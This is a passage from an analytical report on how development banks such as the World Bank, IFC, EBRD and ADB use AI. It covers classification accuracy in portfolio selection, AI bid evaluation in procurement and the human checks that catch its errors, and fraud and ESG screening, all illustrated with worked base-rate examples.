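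The test set can still be too small to measure recall precisely. If a tenth of documents are relevant, a test set of 100 contains about ten relevant ones. A model that finds eight of those ten has a recall of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 94%.

### Why the guidance accepted a recall of 0.75

The Independent Evaluation Group's advice on testing comes from *Balancing Innovation and Rigor* (2025), a guidance note the group wrote with the evaluation office of the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a United Nations agency that finances rural projects. The two offices tested language models on four tasks and found that the models classified text quite well.

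For classification, the note uses accuracy, precision, recall, balanced accuracy and the F1 score. The differences between these measures matter when relevant documents are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents are relevant. The AI flags 125, of which 75 are relevant. It misses the other 25 relevant documents and correctly rejects 850 irrelevant ones. Its recall is therefore 0.75 and its precision is 0.60.

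Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 92.5%, but software that rejected every document would score 90%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of relevant documents that the AI flags and the share of irrelevant ones that it rejects. Here it is about 85%, compared with 50% for rejecting everything. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, here 0.67. It weights them equally, although they are not equally important to a bank whose staff will read the flagged documents.

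The example uses the values that the Independent Evaluation Group thought could be sufficient for the first stage of a structured literature review, especially when relevant items are rare. These values had been sufficient in one of the group's evaluations. The group sets minimum values according to the task and wants higher ones when more depends on the result, such as when judging whether a portfolio has met its main targets.

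There is a good case for that leniency in a literature search, because important findings tend to appear in several papers, and the papers the search finds will cite some of those it missed. Glandon (2026), in *Navigating AI & Digitalization in M&E*, a working paper on monitoring and evaluation, similarly points out that the same AI technique can suit a first survey of stakeholders' concerns but need much stricter checks when it supports claims about what caused a result.

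A project portfolio has much less of this redundancy. When the evaluation reports how many projects succeeded, no other project can replace a missing one. The missing projects may also differ from the rest. Suppose 60 of the 100 relevant projects come from the Bank's environment department and 40 from its agriculture department. The AI misses three environment projects and 22 agriculture projects, because the agriculture documents use different words for conservation. The environment department's share of the portfolio then rises from 60% to 76%, and a reader would conclude that few agricultural projects protect nature.

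In the group's preliminary portfolio, 113 of the 141 conservation projects (80%) belonged to the environment department. This share is plausible because conservation is a large part of that department's work. But it also depends on which projects the search terms and the model left out, so it would be more convincing with a check of the rejected projects.

These results come from older models. The group began its experiments in spring 2023 and used Mistral 7b for a plan it published in 2024. A leading model from late 2026 would probably have a higher recall on the same task. Neither the group's 2026 plan nor the description of *AI in Action* reports precision or recall, so it isn't clear from them how much higher.

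The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie) used a more recent model, GPT-5, to extract information from hundreds of research proposals and publications, such as whether a study was open about its methods. It reports that the model was 90% to 100% accurate compared with human annotations, depending on the complexity of the item. This result is encouraging but hard to compare with the guidance note's figures. If only a tenth of the documents described a certain practice, software could reach 90% accuracy without finding any of them.

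### What a reviewer can recover

As in the earlier resettlement search, a reviewer who reads only the flagged documents can remove the 50 false alarms but can't recover any of the 25 misses. Precision rises from 60% to 100%, while recall stays at 75%. Someone who checked only the finished portfolio would not notice the missing projects, because every project in it belongs there.

The table compares several ways of dividing the work, assuming that reviewers spend five minutes on each document and make no mistakes. The broader prompt tells the AI to include doubtful cases, so it flags 250 documents, of which 95 are relevant.

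| What people read | Documents read | Hours | Relevant documents in the final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged documents | 125 | 10 | 75 |
| Flagged documents and a random 100 of the rejected ones | 225 | 19 | About 78 |
| Flagged documents after a broader prompt | 250 | 21 | 95 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 83 | 100 |

The broader prompt gives the better portfolio once people have removed the false alarms, even though its precision of only 38% would look worse in a software test. Where a reviewer reads everything the AI flags, a bank should usually accept low precision in exchange for high recall. However, a reviewer who rejects six documents out of ten may start to skim, which limits how low precision can go.

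The random sample is meant to show whether relevant documents have been wrongly rejected. If 25 of the 875 rejected documents are relevant, a random sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. It would recover only about three on average, so it is a poor way to find all the missed documents in a portfolio.

The bank will learn much less about how many relevant documents the AI missed. If the sample contains three, the best estimate is that the AI missed 26, but the 95% interval runs from about 9 to 74, which puts recall between about 50% and 89%. If the sample contains none, the bank can be fairly confident that recall is at least 75%. To be equally confident of at least 90%, it would have to read about 250 rejected documents and find nothing relevant.

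Better models make the sample less informative. If the AI still flagged 125 documents but missed only five relevant ones, a random sample of 100 rejected documents would contain none of the five more than half the time. The sample would therefore most likely contain no relevant documents whether the AI had missed five or none. Missing five may not matter for a general portfolio, but it does if one of them covers the only project that displaced people.

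Evaluators could find more of the wrongly rejected documents by reading every rejected document that has a related project code or contains one of the search terms several times, and a smaller random sample of the rest. They would have to keep the two sets separate when estimating recall, because they chose the first set to contain more errors than average.

3ie has people review 10% to 15% of the output from each data extraction, partly to find fields that need more attention. Correcting only the errors in this sample would remove a small share of the total. Suppose, however, that the software fills in 20 fields for each document and the sample shows that the one on stakeholder engagement is often wrong. The team can then rewrite the instructions and extract that field again for every document. Most of the benefit comes from this second extraction, which corrects data from documents that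 nobody has reviewed.

### How good are the human labels?

All these measures treat a human label as the truth. The group calls such labels "ground truth", but people who sort documents also make mistakes and disagree with each other.

Suppose two analysts independently search the 1,000 documents for projects involving resettlement. Each marks 100 documents. They both mark 70 of the same documents and both leave 870 unmarked, so they agree on 94% of the total. Most of that agreement is easy to reach when 90% of documents are irrelevant, because two people who each marked 100 documents at random would agree on about 82%.

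Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between coders, corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67, which is much less reassuring than the raw agreement of 94%.

Suppose two analysts label the same documents, and the second finds 70% of those the first marked as relevant. If the bank treats the first analyst's labels as correct, the second has a recall of 0.70. An AI with a recall of 0.75 would find more of the documents on the first analyst's list than a trained colleague does. A recall figure is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of human agreement. A recall of 0.75 is poor if two people would agree on nearly every relevant document, but may be close to the practical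 limit if they wouldn't.

When two analysts label the same document differently, the definition is often unclear. One may count a family that loses only its farmland as resettled, while the other counts only families that lose their homes. Writing down a rule is better than asking a third person to settle each case, because without a rule the same disagreement would recur with the next document. Both analysts can then label a new batch to check whether agreement improves.

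Rechecking can also change the AI's score. If a specialist reads the 25 documents that the AI missed and decides that ten of them don't involve resettlement, recall rises from 75% to 83%. But rechecking only the apparent errors tends to overstate the AI's accuracy, because it misses cases where the AI and the analyst made the same mistake. The specialist should also read some of the documents on which they agreed. The analysts need to label their documents before seeing the AI's answers, or the comparison will partly measure how much the AI influenced them.

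Glandon, who also co-wrote the group's AI strategy, suggests that language models may, in some conditions, handle large amounts of text more consistently than people working as a team under time pressure. He adds that the result is valid only if the categories make sense in context. An AI that always excludes farmland from resettlement, for example, is consistent but wrong by the Bank's definition.

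Apparent model errors sometimes come from problems in the evidence. 3ie used a model to classify thousands of photographs of fishponds. The model labelled some as showing no pond and others as showing black water, and both labels looked like errors. When people opened the images, they found photographs taken in the dark. The labels may have described the photographs reasonably, but they were useless as evidence about the ponds. The team found the cause partly because it had also asked the model for a plain description of each image.

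### Summaries and the EBRD's Lessons Bot

Because a text has no single correct summary to compare against, the guidance note uses three other measures, which are faithfulness (whether the summary agrees with its source), relevance (whether it selects the most important content) and coherence (the overall quality of the sentences). The models scored well on all three, though the note also reports trouble with completeness and relevance when the models extracted information or combined several texts.

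The irrigation summary would fail on faithfulness, but a summary that left out displacement could score well on faithfulness and coherence. Only a test of relevance or completeness could reveal the omission.

One way to test completeness is to have a specialist read 30 source documents and, before seeing the AI summaries, list the ten facts that each summary should include. If the summaries contain 255 of the 300 facts, completeness is 85%. The bank can then check which 45 facts are missing. If 30 of them concern displacement, those omissions may have a single cause that the bank can fix. A shared cause is less likely if the missing facts are scattered across many topics.

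Lessons Bot, an assistant at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), has a similar limitation. It answers questions using more than 300 evaluation reports by the EBRD and other development banks, and links to the exact page behind a statement. The bot uses technology from Microsoft, which also published *Learning the lessons* (Wall, 2026), an article that quotes an EBRD manager: "The responsibility lies with the human". The bank trains staff to check facts and follow the references.

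Users can't tell from the references which reports the bot failed to find. According to Wall, about 68% of users are frontline bankers. If the bot missed a 2014 evaluation of a failed solar farm, a banker preparing a similar loan probably wouldn't notice, but an evaluator who had worked on that report might notice immediately.

Around three quarters of users who answered an internal survey reported higher productivity, less manual effort and better insight, and work that would have taken months took days. The article has no figures on how accurate the answers are or how often users follow the links. To measure accuracy, the EBRD's evaluators could write 50 questions for which they already know the relevant reports, and count how many of those reports the bot cites. The software's records should show how often users open a source before they copy an answer. More than ten other international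 financial institutions now use the bot, and one such test could benefit them all.

### AI in the review of completion reports

The Independent Evaluation Group also validates the completion reports in which World Bank teams evaluate their own projects. Its *IEG Annual Report 2025* records 307 validations in fiscal year 2025, covering every report the group received. Reviewers work from the completion report and an interview with the project team's last leader. They rate the project by the same criteria as the team and assess the report's evidence, analysis and internal consistency.

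The group is now testing AI in this work. Its 2026 plan refers to "initial piloting", and its AI strategy has a separate objective for validation. It has published no results from the pilots, so AI's effect on the quality of validations is unknown.

Unlike selecting a portfolio, validation is already a human check on somebody else's judgement. An AI could usefully compare the figures in a report's text with those in its tables, or flag a rating that the evidence doesn't seem to support, and a reviewer can check either result in minutes. Having the AI propose a rating is riskier because its rating could anchor the reviewer. The reviewer should therefore record a rating first and then compare it with the AI's.

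The interview also needs protection. A new template, due for launch in 2026, fills in parts of the completion report automatically from other project documents. This should save time and prevent transcription errors, but it could also carry a mistake from an earlier document into the completion report. An AI that checked the report against that document would miss the mistake because the two would match. The former team leader might remember that the reservoir displaced eleven households, even if no document mentions them.

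The group will face pressure to work faster. It expects to complete 315 validations of World Bank projects in fiscal year 2027. Its validations of IFC investments should rise from 74 in 2025 to 190 in 2027 and about 300 a year by 2028, as IFC starts to evaluate all its mature investments. To cover the cost, the group plans to produce slightly fewer large evaluations. If AI halves the time needed to draft a validation, managers may be tempted to use all the time saved for more validations, leaving no more time than before to check each draft.

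The group could test the pilots on past validations. It could select 50 completion reports whose ratings its reviewers lowered and give them, without the original validations, to other reviewers using the AI. If these reviewers lower only 20 of the ratings, the new process may be too lenient, though some of the original decisions may have been wrong. The test should also include reports whose ratings the group left unchanged, to show whether the AI makes reviewers too harsh. The group should use unpublished validations, because many are public and a model may have learned the original ratings during training.

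Errors in validation can affect research years later. *Innovation Patterns in the World Bank Group Portfolio*, by Agapitova, Nedayvoda and colleagues, used generative AI to analyse more than 7,500 of the group's project evaluations from 1998 to 2025 and found that innovative projects performed better on average. Nearly all of those evaluations predate the pilots. But if AI later helps to write validations and tends to describe successful projects as innovative, a similar study in 2035 could find a link between innovation and performance that the AI's descriptions had created.

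### Managers who know less than the analysts

Normally, an evaluator's manager would be the next person to catch a bad classification. But in the Independent Evaluation Group's *Quality first*, director-general Sabine Bernabè and head of evaluation methods Estelle Raimondo write that "the hierarchy can't be omniscient" and describe a significant gap in knowledge between the analysts, data scientists and evaluators who do the work and the managers who check it.

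A manager who reads the finished biodiversity report sees 141 projects and a paragraph on method. She can judge whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, but she can't tell from the report whether a different prompt would have returned 170, so her approval is weak evidence that the portfolio is complete.

The group responds by having colleagues with the right skills check each other's work, which it calls peer governance. Its community of data scientists, analysts and evaluators, where staff already discuss what has and hasn't worked, now has a formal role, as does a new AI Review Board. New or high-risk uses must follow specific protocols, and the group has chosen not to use AI for some very sensitive tasks, such as analysing interviews with vulnerable people. It also says it publishes its accuracy metrics and methods.

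Peers are more likely than managers to notice that a team tested a prompt on the same documents it used to write the prompt, but they are also less independent. People who build and use the same tools may share assumptions about them, and an analyst may hesitate to criticise a colleague who will be reviewing the analyst's work next month. A peer reviewer could reduce this problem by labelling some of the documents herself before looking at the team's results, then comparing the two.

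Managers can ask useful questions without understanding the model or seeing the prompt. For a portfolio, they can ask how many rejected documents a person read, how many of those turned out to be relevant, and how often two analysts working separately agreed. If a team selected 125 projects from 1,000 and nobody read any of the other 875, the manager can send the work back.

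## Procurement: drafting documents and evaluating bids

An AI error in procurement can cause a company to lose a contract and leave a project paying more for worse work, while a similar error in an evaluation portfolio can distort a percentage. The World Bank's detailed rules on who reviews a purchase and when make it possible to follow an error from one check to the next.

### Who decides what

When the World Bank lends money for a canal or a hospital scanner, the borrower handles the purchase. A ministry or project agency writes the tender documents, evaluates the bids, and awards and manages the contract. Under the World Bank's *Procurement Regulations for IPF Borrowers* (2025), the Bank checks that the borrower follows the agreed rules. In a prior review, the borrower sends the Bank its documents at each main step and waits for a "no-objection" before continuing. In a post review, the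 Bank or an outside auditor examines the purchase afterwards.

The type of review normally depends on the contract's estimated cost and the procurement risk. The table gives the costs, in millions of US dollars, at which the World Bank's 2026 procurement procedure requires prior review.

| Purchase | High risk | Substantial risk | Moderate risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, such as canals and roads | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
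| Goods, IT and non-consulting services | 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Consulting firms | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Individual consultants | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Some purchases need prior review at any value, including those in which the borrower negotiates with bidders after a competition. Urgent purchases after a disaster or conflict are normally exempt. Each year, the Bank also selects for post review at least 10% of the contracts across its portfolio that had no prior review.

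In a prior review, the Bank's project team leader recommends a decision and arranges any technical review. A procurement manager, or an accredited specialist acting for the manager, has seven business days from receiving the complete file to decide whether to grant clearance. The team leader then decides whether to issue the no-objection. Full accreditation requires an advanced degree, at least five years of relevant experience and a test on the procurement rules.

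The largest contracts go to a review committee, and the Chief Procurement Officer decides whether to clear them. In March 2025, the Bank set the committee's threshold at US$25 million for every type of purchase. Since July 2026, the threshold for works contracts has been US$50 million where the risk is high or substantial and US$125 million where it is moderate or low.

Neither the 2026 procedure nor the seven main sections of the procurement regulations mention artificial intelligence. The procedure uses the abbreviation "AI" only for the Bank's Access to Information policy. Two general rules in the regulations would still affect the use of artificial intelligence. A borrower may use an electronic procurement system only if the Bank is satisfied with its security, confidentiality and audit trail, among other things. The borrower must also keep information about the evaluation from anyone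 without authorised access until it announces the result, so a ministry that pasted bids into a public chatbot would probably break the rules. Neither document specifies how much of an AI-written report an evaluator should check.

### How well review worked before AI

Much of the public evidence on human review comes from *Making Procurement Work Better* (2024), an assessment of the World Bank's 2016 procurement reform by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group. Borrowers award about 10,000 contracts a year under the Bank's investment projects, in more than 100 countries. A Bank official quoted by New Zealand Government Procurement gave a figure of around 40,000 procurements a year, across more than 1,500 projects. The evaluation covered 713 projects, which probably explains only part of the difference.

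The reform cut the number of purchases that needed prior review by more than 90%. Partly as a result, the median time for a purchase fell from over three months to about two. Purchases with prior review still took about five months, although borrowers often learned from these reviews how to run a tender.

With fewer checks beforehand, the later ones matter more, but *Making Procurement Work Better* found that fewer than 10% of projects had a post-review report by their second year. A borrower could therefore repeat a mistake in several contracts before a post reviewer pointed it out. Complaints took about 170 days on average. That may have improved, since the World Bank's slides for an event in Dhaka list better complaint handling among its recent changes (World Bank 2026).

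About half of projects still had problems processing purchases. Poorly prepared tender documents and slow bid evaluation came up repeatedly, and such problems could double the time a purchase took. So before AI, human review was often late and covered only some contracts. These figures don't show how many errors reviewers found in the files they read.

### What Project IQ does

The World Bank has built an AI platform, Project IQ, to speed up this work. The Bank's procurement specialist Michael Osborne described it in the talk where he said AI could finish an evaluation report in under 30 minutes, according to The Nation Thailand (2026). It brings a project's procurement plans into one system, where managers can find the information they need to choose the next step and add tasks missing from the plan. It also uses data from more than 15,000 Bank projects to predict delays and other risks.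 Its most important functions here are writing bid evaluation reports and terms of reference, which tell a consultant what work the borrower wants.

The Bank first tried the platform on projects in the Pacific. Evaluating contractors' proposals had previously taken nearly six months on average. Osborne said the platform cut procurement delays on the Pacific projects by as much as 87%. One project that had been stuck at 2% completion for years reached nearly 18% in nine months. Senior management has approved wider use, starting with pilots in more countries.

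These figures come from a newspaper's account of a talk by someone presenting the platform, and need to be confirmed by a published evaluation of the pilot. The account gives no error rate and no rule on who must check a report. The 87% is a maximum, so the typical reduction was presumably smaller. The stuck project may have sped up partly because it was in a pilot and senior people were watching it. Projects that have stalled for years also have more room to improve than most.

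The starting point is also uncertain, because Osborne's six months for evaluation alone is longer than the evaluation group's median of five months for an entire purchase with prior review. Both figures could be right, since a few very slow cases raise an average much more than a median. But there would then be less time to save on a typical purchase than the six-month figure suggests.

Software also can't shorten the waiting periods in the rules. In a large international tender, bidders usually submit two envelopes, one with their qualifications and technical offer and the other with their price. The borrower must wait ten business days after announcing the technical results before it opens the prices, and another ten between announcing the intended winner and awarding the contract. If the Bank also takes its full seven business days to review each of the two evaluation reports, these steps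 take 34 business days, or nearly seven weeks, however quickly software writes the reports.

Osborne gave the example of medical equipment bids, which took around 11 months to review and approve and would now take a few days. A few days could be enough for a small purchase, or for the evaluation alone, but not for the whole process from bids to contract in a tender of this kind.

### Errors in the tender documents

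Osborne said that terms of reference used to take nearly six months on average and that AI can now write them in seconds. Much of the six months was probably spent getting several offices to agree on what to buy. A quick draft may help them start that discussion, but they still have to reach an agreement.

An error in a tender document affects every bidder, and even a careful evaluator will later apply it. Suppose the software drafts a specification for an X-ray machine from an old tender and copies one manufacturer's catalogue number. The regulations require borrowers to avoid brand names and to add "or equivalent" where they can't. If nobody notices that "or equivalent" is missing, other manufacturers may not bid, and the evaluation report won't reveal the problem because the only bidder will have met the specification.

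More people check these documents than check most evaluations. The Bank's procurement manager or a delegate must clear all terms of reference for consultants, whatever the contract's value, and the team leader must clear technical specifications. Bidders also read the documents closely. In an open international tender, they normally have at least 30 business days to prepare their bids, and they can ask the borrower for clarification. The borrower must send its answer to everyone who received the documents, so one manufacturer's question could lead the borrower to correct the X-ray specification for every bidder before bids arrive.

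Bidders are less likely to point out omissions. If the draft for the X-ray machine omits maintenance and staff training, every bidder can offer a lower price, and the hospital may discover the gap only when the machine breaks down. Before reading the draft, someone at the borrower who knows how hospitals use such machines should list what the contract must cover.

The evaluation group found that the procurement strategy every project must prepare was typically generic, with similar content across many projects, and that few teams used it systematically. AI that draws on past projects could make this worse by producing more such text with less effort. But poorly prepared documents are a common cause of delay, and AI could plausibly find missing sections or contradictory dates faster than a person. Both effects are possible in the same document, so a reviewer should spend less time checking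 whether it is complete and well written, and more time checking whether it fits the specific project.

### Following one error through the checks

Suppose a ministry invites international bids for an irrigation canal and uses AI to evaluate them. To qualify, a company must have completed two similar contracts with a combined value of at least US$10 million. One bidder has completed two such contracts, worth US$6 million and US$5 million, so it qualifies. The AI applies the US$10 million minimum to each contract, excludes the company and writes in its report, "Similar experience: requirement not met."

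The table shows who could catch the error and what they would need to see.

| Who could catch it | What they normally have | What they need to see | What they can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry's evaluation committee | The AI's report, the tender documents and every bid | The exact requirement next to the bidder's list of past contracts | The exclusion, before the ministry announces it |
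| The Bank's reviewer, in a prior review | The report and the tender documents | The exact requirement and the value of each past contract, which may be only in the bid | The exclusion, before the ministry opens the prices |
| The excluded bidder | Its own bid, the tender documents and a notice of the result | The specific reason, for example that no single contract reached US$10 million | The exclusion, if it complains in time |
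| Whoever answers the complaint | The complaint and the ministry's file | The requirement and the bid, before rereading the AI's report | The exclusion, after a delay |
| The post reviewer, if the contract is in the sample | The ministry's records | The rejected bid as well as the winning one | Mainly future tenders, because the ministry has signed the contract |

The committee has the best chance of catching a wrongful exclusion by the AI. In the evaluation group's data on open tenders with prior review, 1,843 purchases attracted 7,310 bidders, or about four each. If each bid is 300 pages long, reading all four at two minutes a page takes 40 hours, but checking one exclusion against the tender documents and the bid might take ten minutes. A committee that can't read everything should therefore check every exclusion. It should also check the proposed winner's qualifications, because the AI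 could accept a company that doesn't qualify.

The Bank's reviewer has less access to the evidence. The regulations require the borrower to submit the evaluation report for prior review but not the bids, which the borrower keeps and must provide if the Bank asks. A reviewer who reads only "requirement not met" has little reason to ask. If the report instead quoted the requirement and gave the two contract values beside it, the reviewer could add six and five and see the problem. The ministry can easily require the software to use that format.

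If the canal's estimated cost is US$8 million and the procurement risk is substantial, there is normally no prior review. The excluded company is then the only outsider likely to catch the error before the ministry signs, because it knows its own record and has a strong reason to read the requirement carefully. But the rule on announcing the technical results doesn't itself list the reasons a notice must give, although the tender documents may. The later notice names the intended winner and must explain why other bids failed, but the ministry doesn't have to send it to a company already told of its exclusion.

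The company may also decide not to complain, because it would be accusing a ministry it hopes to work for again and may not know that software made the mistake. Any complaint goes to the ministry. In a prior review, the Bank must be satisfied with the ministry's answer before the ministry can continue. The draft answer has to set out the issue, the evidence, the decision and the reasoning, so it should show the requirement next to the contract values. For contracts without prior review, the Bank normally just forwards any complaint to the ministry. An official there might then use the same software to check its first answer and get the same misreading.

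If nobody catches the error, the ministry never opens the excluded company's price envelope and returns it sealed after signing the contract. Suppose the price inside is US$800,000 below the winner's and the technical offer is just as good. The project then overpays by US$800,000, and nothing in the file shows it. The ministry must publish the names of rejected bidders and the reasons, so someone could still question the exclusion, but only after the ministry has awarded the contract.

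A rough calculation shows that the number of companies wrongly excluded depends heavily on the first check. Suppose AI reports wrongly exclude 100 companies across many tenders, and committees catch half of the errors. If the Bank's reviewers catch 30% of the remaining 50, and complaints correct 40% of those still left, 21 companies stay excluded, compared with 30 without prior review. A 10% post-review sample would include about three of those 30, and reviewers who catch 60% of errors would find about two of them, too late for the companies concerned. If the committees caught 90% of the errors, only about four companies would stay excluded with prior review and six without it. All these rates are assumptions, and in practice the checks would often miss the same errors.

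### Scores that have no single right answer

A reviewer can fairly easily correct a misread requirement by consulting the tender documents, but quality scores are harder to check. Since September 2023, most international tenders using the Bank's standard documents have had to score bids on quality as well as price. Quality now counts for 50% to 80% of the total score in contracts of US$10 million or more where the procurement risk is high or substantial.

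Small differences in these scores can decide a contract. Suppose quality counts for 60% and price for 40%. Company A scores 80 for quality and 90 for price, which gives it 84 overall. Company B scores 76 and 95, for a total of 83.6. If the AI had given company A one point less for quality, company B would have won. A reviewer can read the bid to check whether company A proposed a full-time safety engineer, but can't confirm the same way whether its construction plan deserves 80 or 79.

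The committee's engineers should therefore score the most heavily weighted criteria before seeing the AI's scores. If their ranking differs from the AI's, or if the top two companies are within a few points of each other, they should reread the bids. This takes longer than checking exclusions and would use up some of the time the software saves.

### What speed is worth

Slow procurement harms people too. In Osborne's example, patients waited for diagnostic equipment while officials spent 11 months on the paperwork. People evaluating bids by hand also misread requirements and get tired, and some favour a company they know. Software that interprets the requirements the same way for every bidder might reduce favouritism, though it would repeat a misreading for every bidder with a similar record.

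AI could make a fair number of errors and still save time overall. Suppose it shortens 100 purchases by 150 days each, saving 15,000 days, but wrongly excludes four companies that complain, and each complaint takes 170 days. The complaints add 680 days, a small fraction of the time saved. Spending an extra week checking every report would add 700 days, slightly more than the complaints. But spending half a day per report checking the exclusions and the winner's qualifications would add only 50 days, so it would save time if it prevented even one complaint.

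This comparison leaves out higher prices, companies that never complain, and those that stop bidding because they no longer trust the process. It also assumes that AI makes more errors than people do, which may be wrong. A borrower could test this by having experts decide which bidders qualified in 100 past tenders, without seeing the original results. It could then compare their answers with the original evaluation and the AI's. The test should include tenders with unusual requirements, because software that handles standard wording well may still confuse a combined value with a value for each contract.

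Producing reports faster could also overload the people who review them. Suppose a Bank specialist normally receives four evaluation reports a month and spends two days on each. If several ministries use AI to clear their backlogs and send her 12 reports in one month, she would need 24 working days, more than a month has. With seven business days to clear each file, she would have to miss deadlines or read less. Her workload should ease once the backlog is gone, since the number of contracts depends mainly on how much the Bank lends. But the extra reports would arrive while the software was new and its errors least familiar, when she should read most carefully.

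Borrowers' staff may also lose some practice at evaluating bids. Many countries already struggle to find trained procurement staff, according to the evaluation group, and officials learn partly by evaluating bids and answering the Bank's questions about them. A ministry could have staff evaluate one tender in ten by hand, which would keep them in practice and give the ministry a sample to compare with the software's evaluations.

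Because Project IQ belongs to the Bank, using it to evaluate bids could also weaken the Bank's independence as a reviewer. If a ministry evaluates bids with the platform, Bank staff will be checking the work of their own institution's software and may be reluctant to find fault with it. The Bank already has a rule for a similar conflict. If a specialist has given a borrower hands-on help with a contract, a different specialist must review the borrower's answer to a complaint about it. The Bank could apply the same principle to Project IQ by having its reviewers check the platform's exclusions against the original bids without using the platform.

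## Due diligence, fraud screening and lending decisions

Software that evaluates bids produces a result for every bidder, so a committee can read them all. But screening software checks thousands of companies or loan files and flags only the few that look suspicious, and a person decides which of those to pursue.

The Public Development Finance Research Program at Peking University describes such alerts as leads for investigators, not final decisions. That rule is sound for the files the software flags, but in practice nobody investigates the others, so for them the software's output is the final decision.

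### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a bank screens 10,000 loan files, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its software flags 90% of the fraudulent files and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts, or about 15%, are for fraudulent files. The software wrongly flags a small share of honest files, but there are 99 honest files for every fraudulent one. Even quite accurate software produces mostly false alarms when the base rate, the share of all files that are fraudulent, is low.

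Investigators would spend 1,170 hours on the alerts at two hours each, including 990 hours on honest files. The next ten alerts also have about a one-in-five chance of all being false. An investigator who has just cleared ten honest borrowers has good reason to expect another, so she may accept the eleventh borrower's explanation without phoning his employer. If investigators wrongly dismiss 30% of the real alerts, they stop 63 frauds and let 27 through.

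Another ten frauds never reach an investigator because they are among the 9,415 files the software didn't flag. Checking a random sample of those files wouldn't help much, since the bank would have to read about 940 for each fraud it found. A tip from a colleague or a run of missed payments is more likely to expose them.

The bank could make the software more sensitive, but the extra frauds caught might not justify the extra investigations. If a new setting found 95% of frauds but flagged 15% of honest files, investigators would get 1,580 alerts, 995 more than before, and catch only five more frauds. If the software kept its original sensitivity but flagged only 1% of honest files, they would get 189 alerts, nearly half of them real frauds. A bank choosing software should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate on files like its own. False alarms also affect honest borrowers, because a farmer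 who waits three weeks for an investigator to clear a loan may miss the planting season.

### Three screening systems

The table describes three systems used in development finance.

| System | What goes in | What comes out | What a person does | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MALENA, at the International Finance Corporation (IFC) | Company reports, news and impact assessments | Risk terms, each marked positive, negative or neutral | Reads the passages and decides what to ask the company | About 91% on test sentences |
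| Integrity due diligence platform, at the Asian Development Bank (ADB) | Ownership information, sanctions data and news | Ownership diagrams and ranked alerts | Assesses the findings for a due diligence checklist | None |
| Crime Detection Unit, at Fannie Mae | Loan files, transactions, property valuations and behavioural data | Flags on unusual patterns | Investigates and decides whether to act | No error rates, only a test on four files |

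### MALENA and the meaning of 91% accuracy

MALENA, short for Machine Learning ESG Analyst, searches text for environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks. IFC began building it in 2019, according to IFC's *Harnessing AI for Better Investment Outcomes*, and opened it to the public in 2024.

In an example from IFC (2024), an asset manager uploads 600 pages of a company's reports and policies and notices that "fraud" appears often. The manager reads those passages, then raises the company's controls with its leadership. In another example, an investor in a port notices that "vulnerable groups" comes up unusually often and plans meetings with people around the site. In both cases, the software helps a person choose what to read or ask but makes no judgement about the investment. *How the World Bank is using AI* (Saldinger, 2024) quotes a World Bank official as saying that staff must verify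 AI output and judge it with their own expertise.

Two World Bank Group specialists, Sandwidi and Mukkolakal, explain the model in *Transformers-Based Approach for a Sustainability Term-Based Sentiment Analysis (STBSA)* (2022). The software looks for terms from a list of about 1,200. When it finds one, it copies the term to the start of the sentence, so that the model gives it more weight, and classifies what the sentence implies about it. In one test sentence, chocolate makers had helped to tackle deforestation, but child labour continued in their supply chain. The model marked "deforestation" positive and "child labor" negative, while a general financial model misclassified "child labor".

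Six analysts spent a year and a half refining the list and labelling 126,480 sentences for training and testing. The model's reported accuracy on 18,940 test sentences was 91.3%, but the separate results for positive, neutral and negative sentences imply 90.2%. For negative sentences, which matter most in due diligence, precision was 89.4% and recall was 91.0%.

These are good results for a 2022 model, but the test was probably easier than real use. Sandwidi and Mukkolakal kept only sentences that at least two analysts agreed on, which removed many ambiguous ones. They also split the sentences at random, so text from the same document could appear in both the training and test sets. The model worked only in English.

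Negative statements also seem to be rarer in use than in the test. By September 2022, the model had marked 7.7% of 14.8 million terms as negative, whereas 22% of the test sentences were negative. In the test, it wrongly marked about 3% of the sentences that were not negative. If its error rates were the same in use, only about 63% of its negative marks would be right, compared with 89% in the test. This is a rough estimate, but it shows that the base rate matters for ESG risks as well as fraud.

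The model's accuracy on sentences differs from its accuracy on companies, because a company's reports may mention a violation more than once. If a serious violation appears in only one sentence, the model has about a 9% chance of failing to mark that sentence negative. If ten sentences mention it, the model will probably catch at least one. Sandwidi and Mukkolakal also cite some project-level evidence, from an experiment on 530 IFC projects in which scores based on early assessment documents worked well as a proxy for specialists' risk assessments. They don't report how many risky projects the scores missed.

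IFC's *About MALENA API* contrasts the 91% with 68% for off-the-shelf models. The 68% comes from the 2022 tests of RoBERTa, a 2019 model that had not yet been trained on ESG text and labelled nearly everything neutral. The comparison therefore can't show whether MALENA is better than a general model from 2026.

### ADB's integrity checks

The Asian Development Bank (ADB) finances governments and companies in Asia and the Pacific. Before ADB invests in a company, staff check who ultimately owns it, whether any of the owners are under sanctions, and whether news reports link them to crime or corruption. Staff used to complete checklists for these checks by hand for each project and repeat the monitoring every year, sometimes using documents in unfamiliar languages.

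In 2019, ADB tested a prototype that automated much of the searching, which it describes in *Intelligent Integrity Due Diligence Platform*. The prototype looked for owners, sanctions and negative news, drew ownership diagrams where the information was online, and added footnotes linking findings to their sources. It also sorted alerts into categories and ranked them as they arrived. ADB used the lessons in a later system, IRIS, which screens and monitors clients across several data sources. ADB's description includes no accuracy figure for either system.

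The footnotes let an analyst open the article and check whether it concerns the right person. A director with a common name may match dozens of stories about other people. A search may also find nothing if an unusual name is spelled differently.

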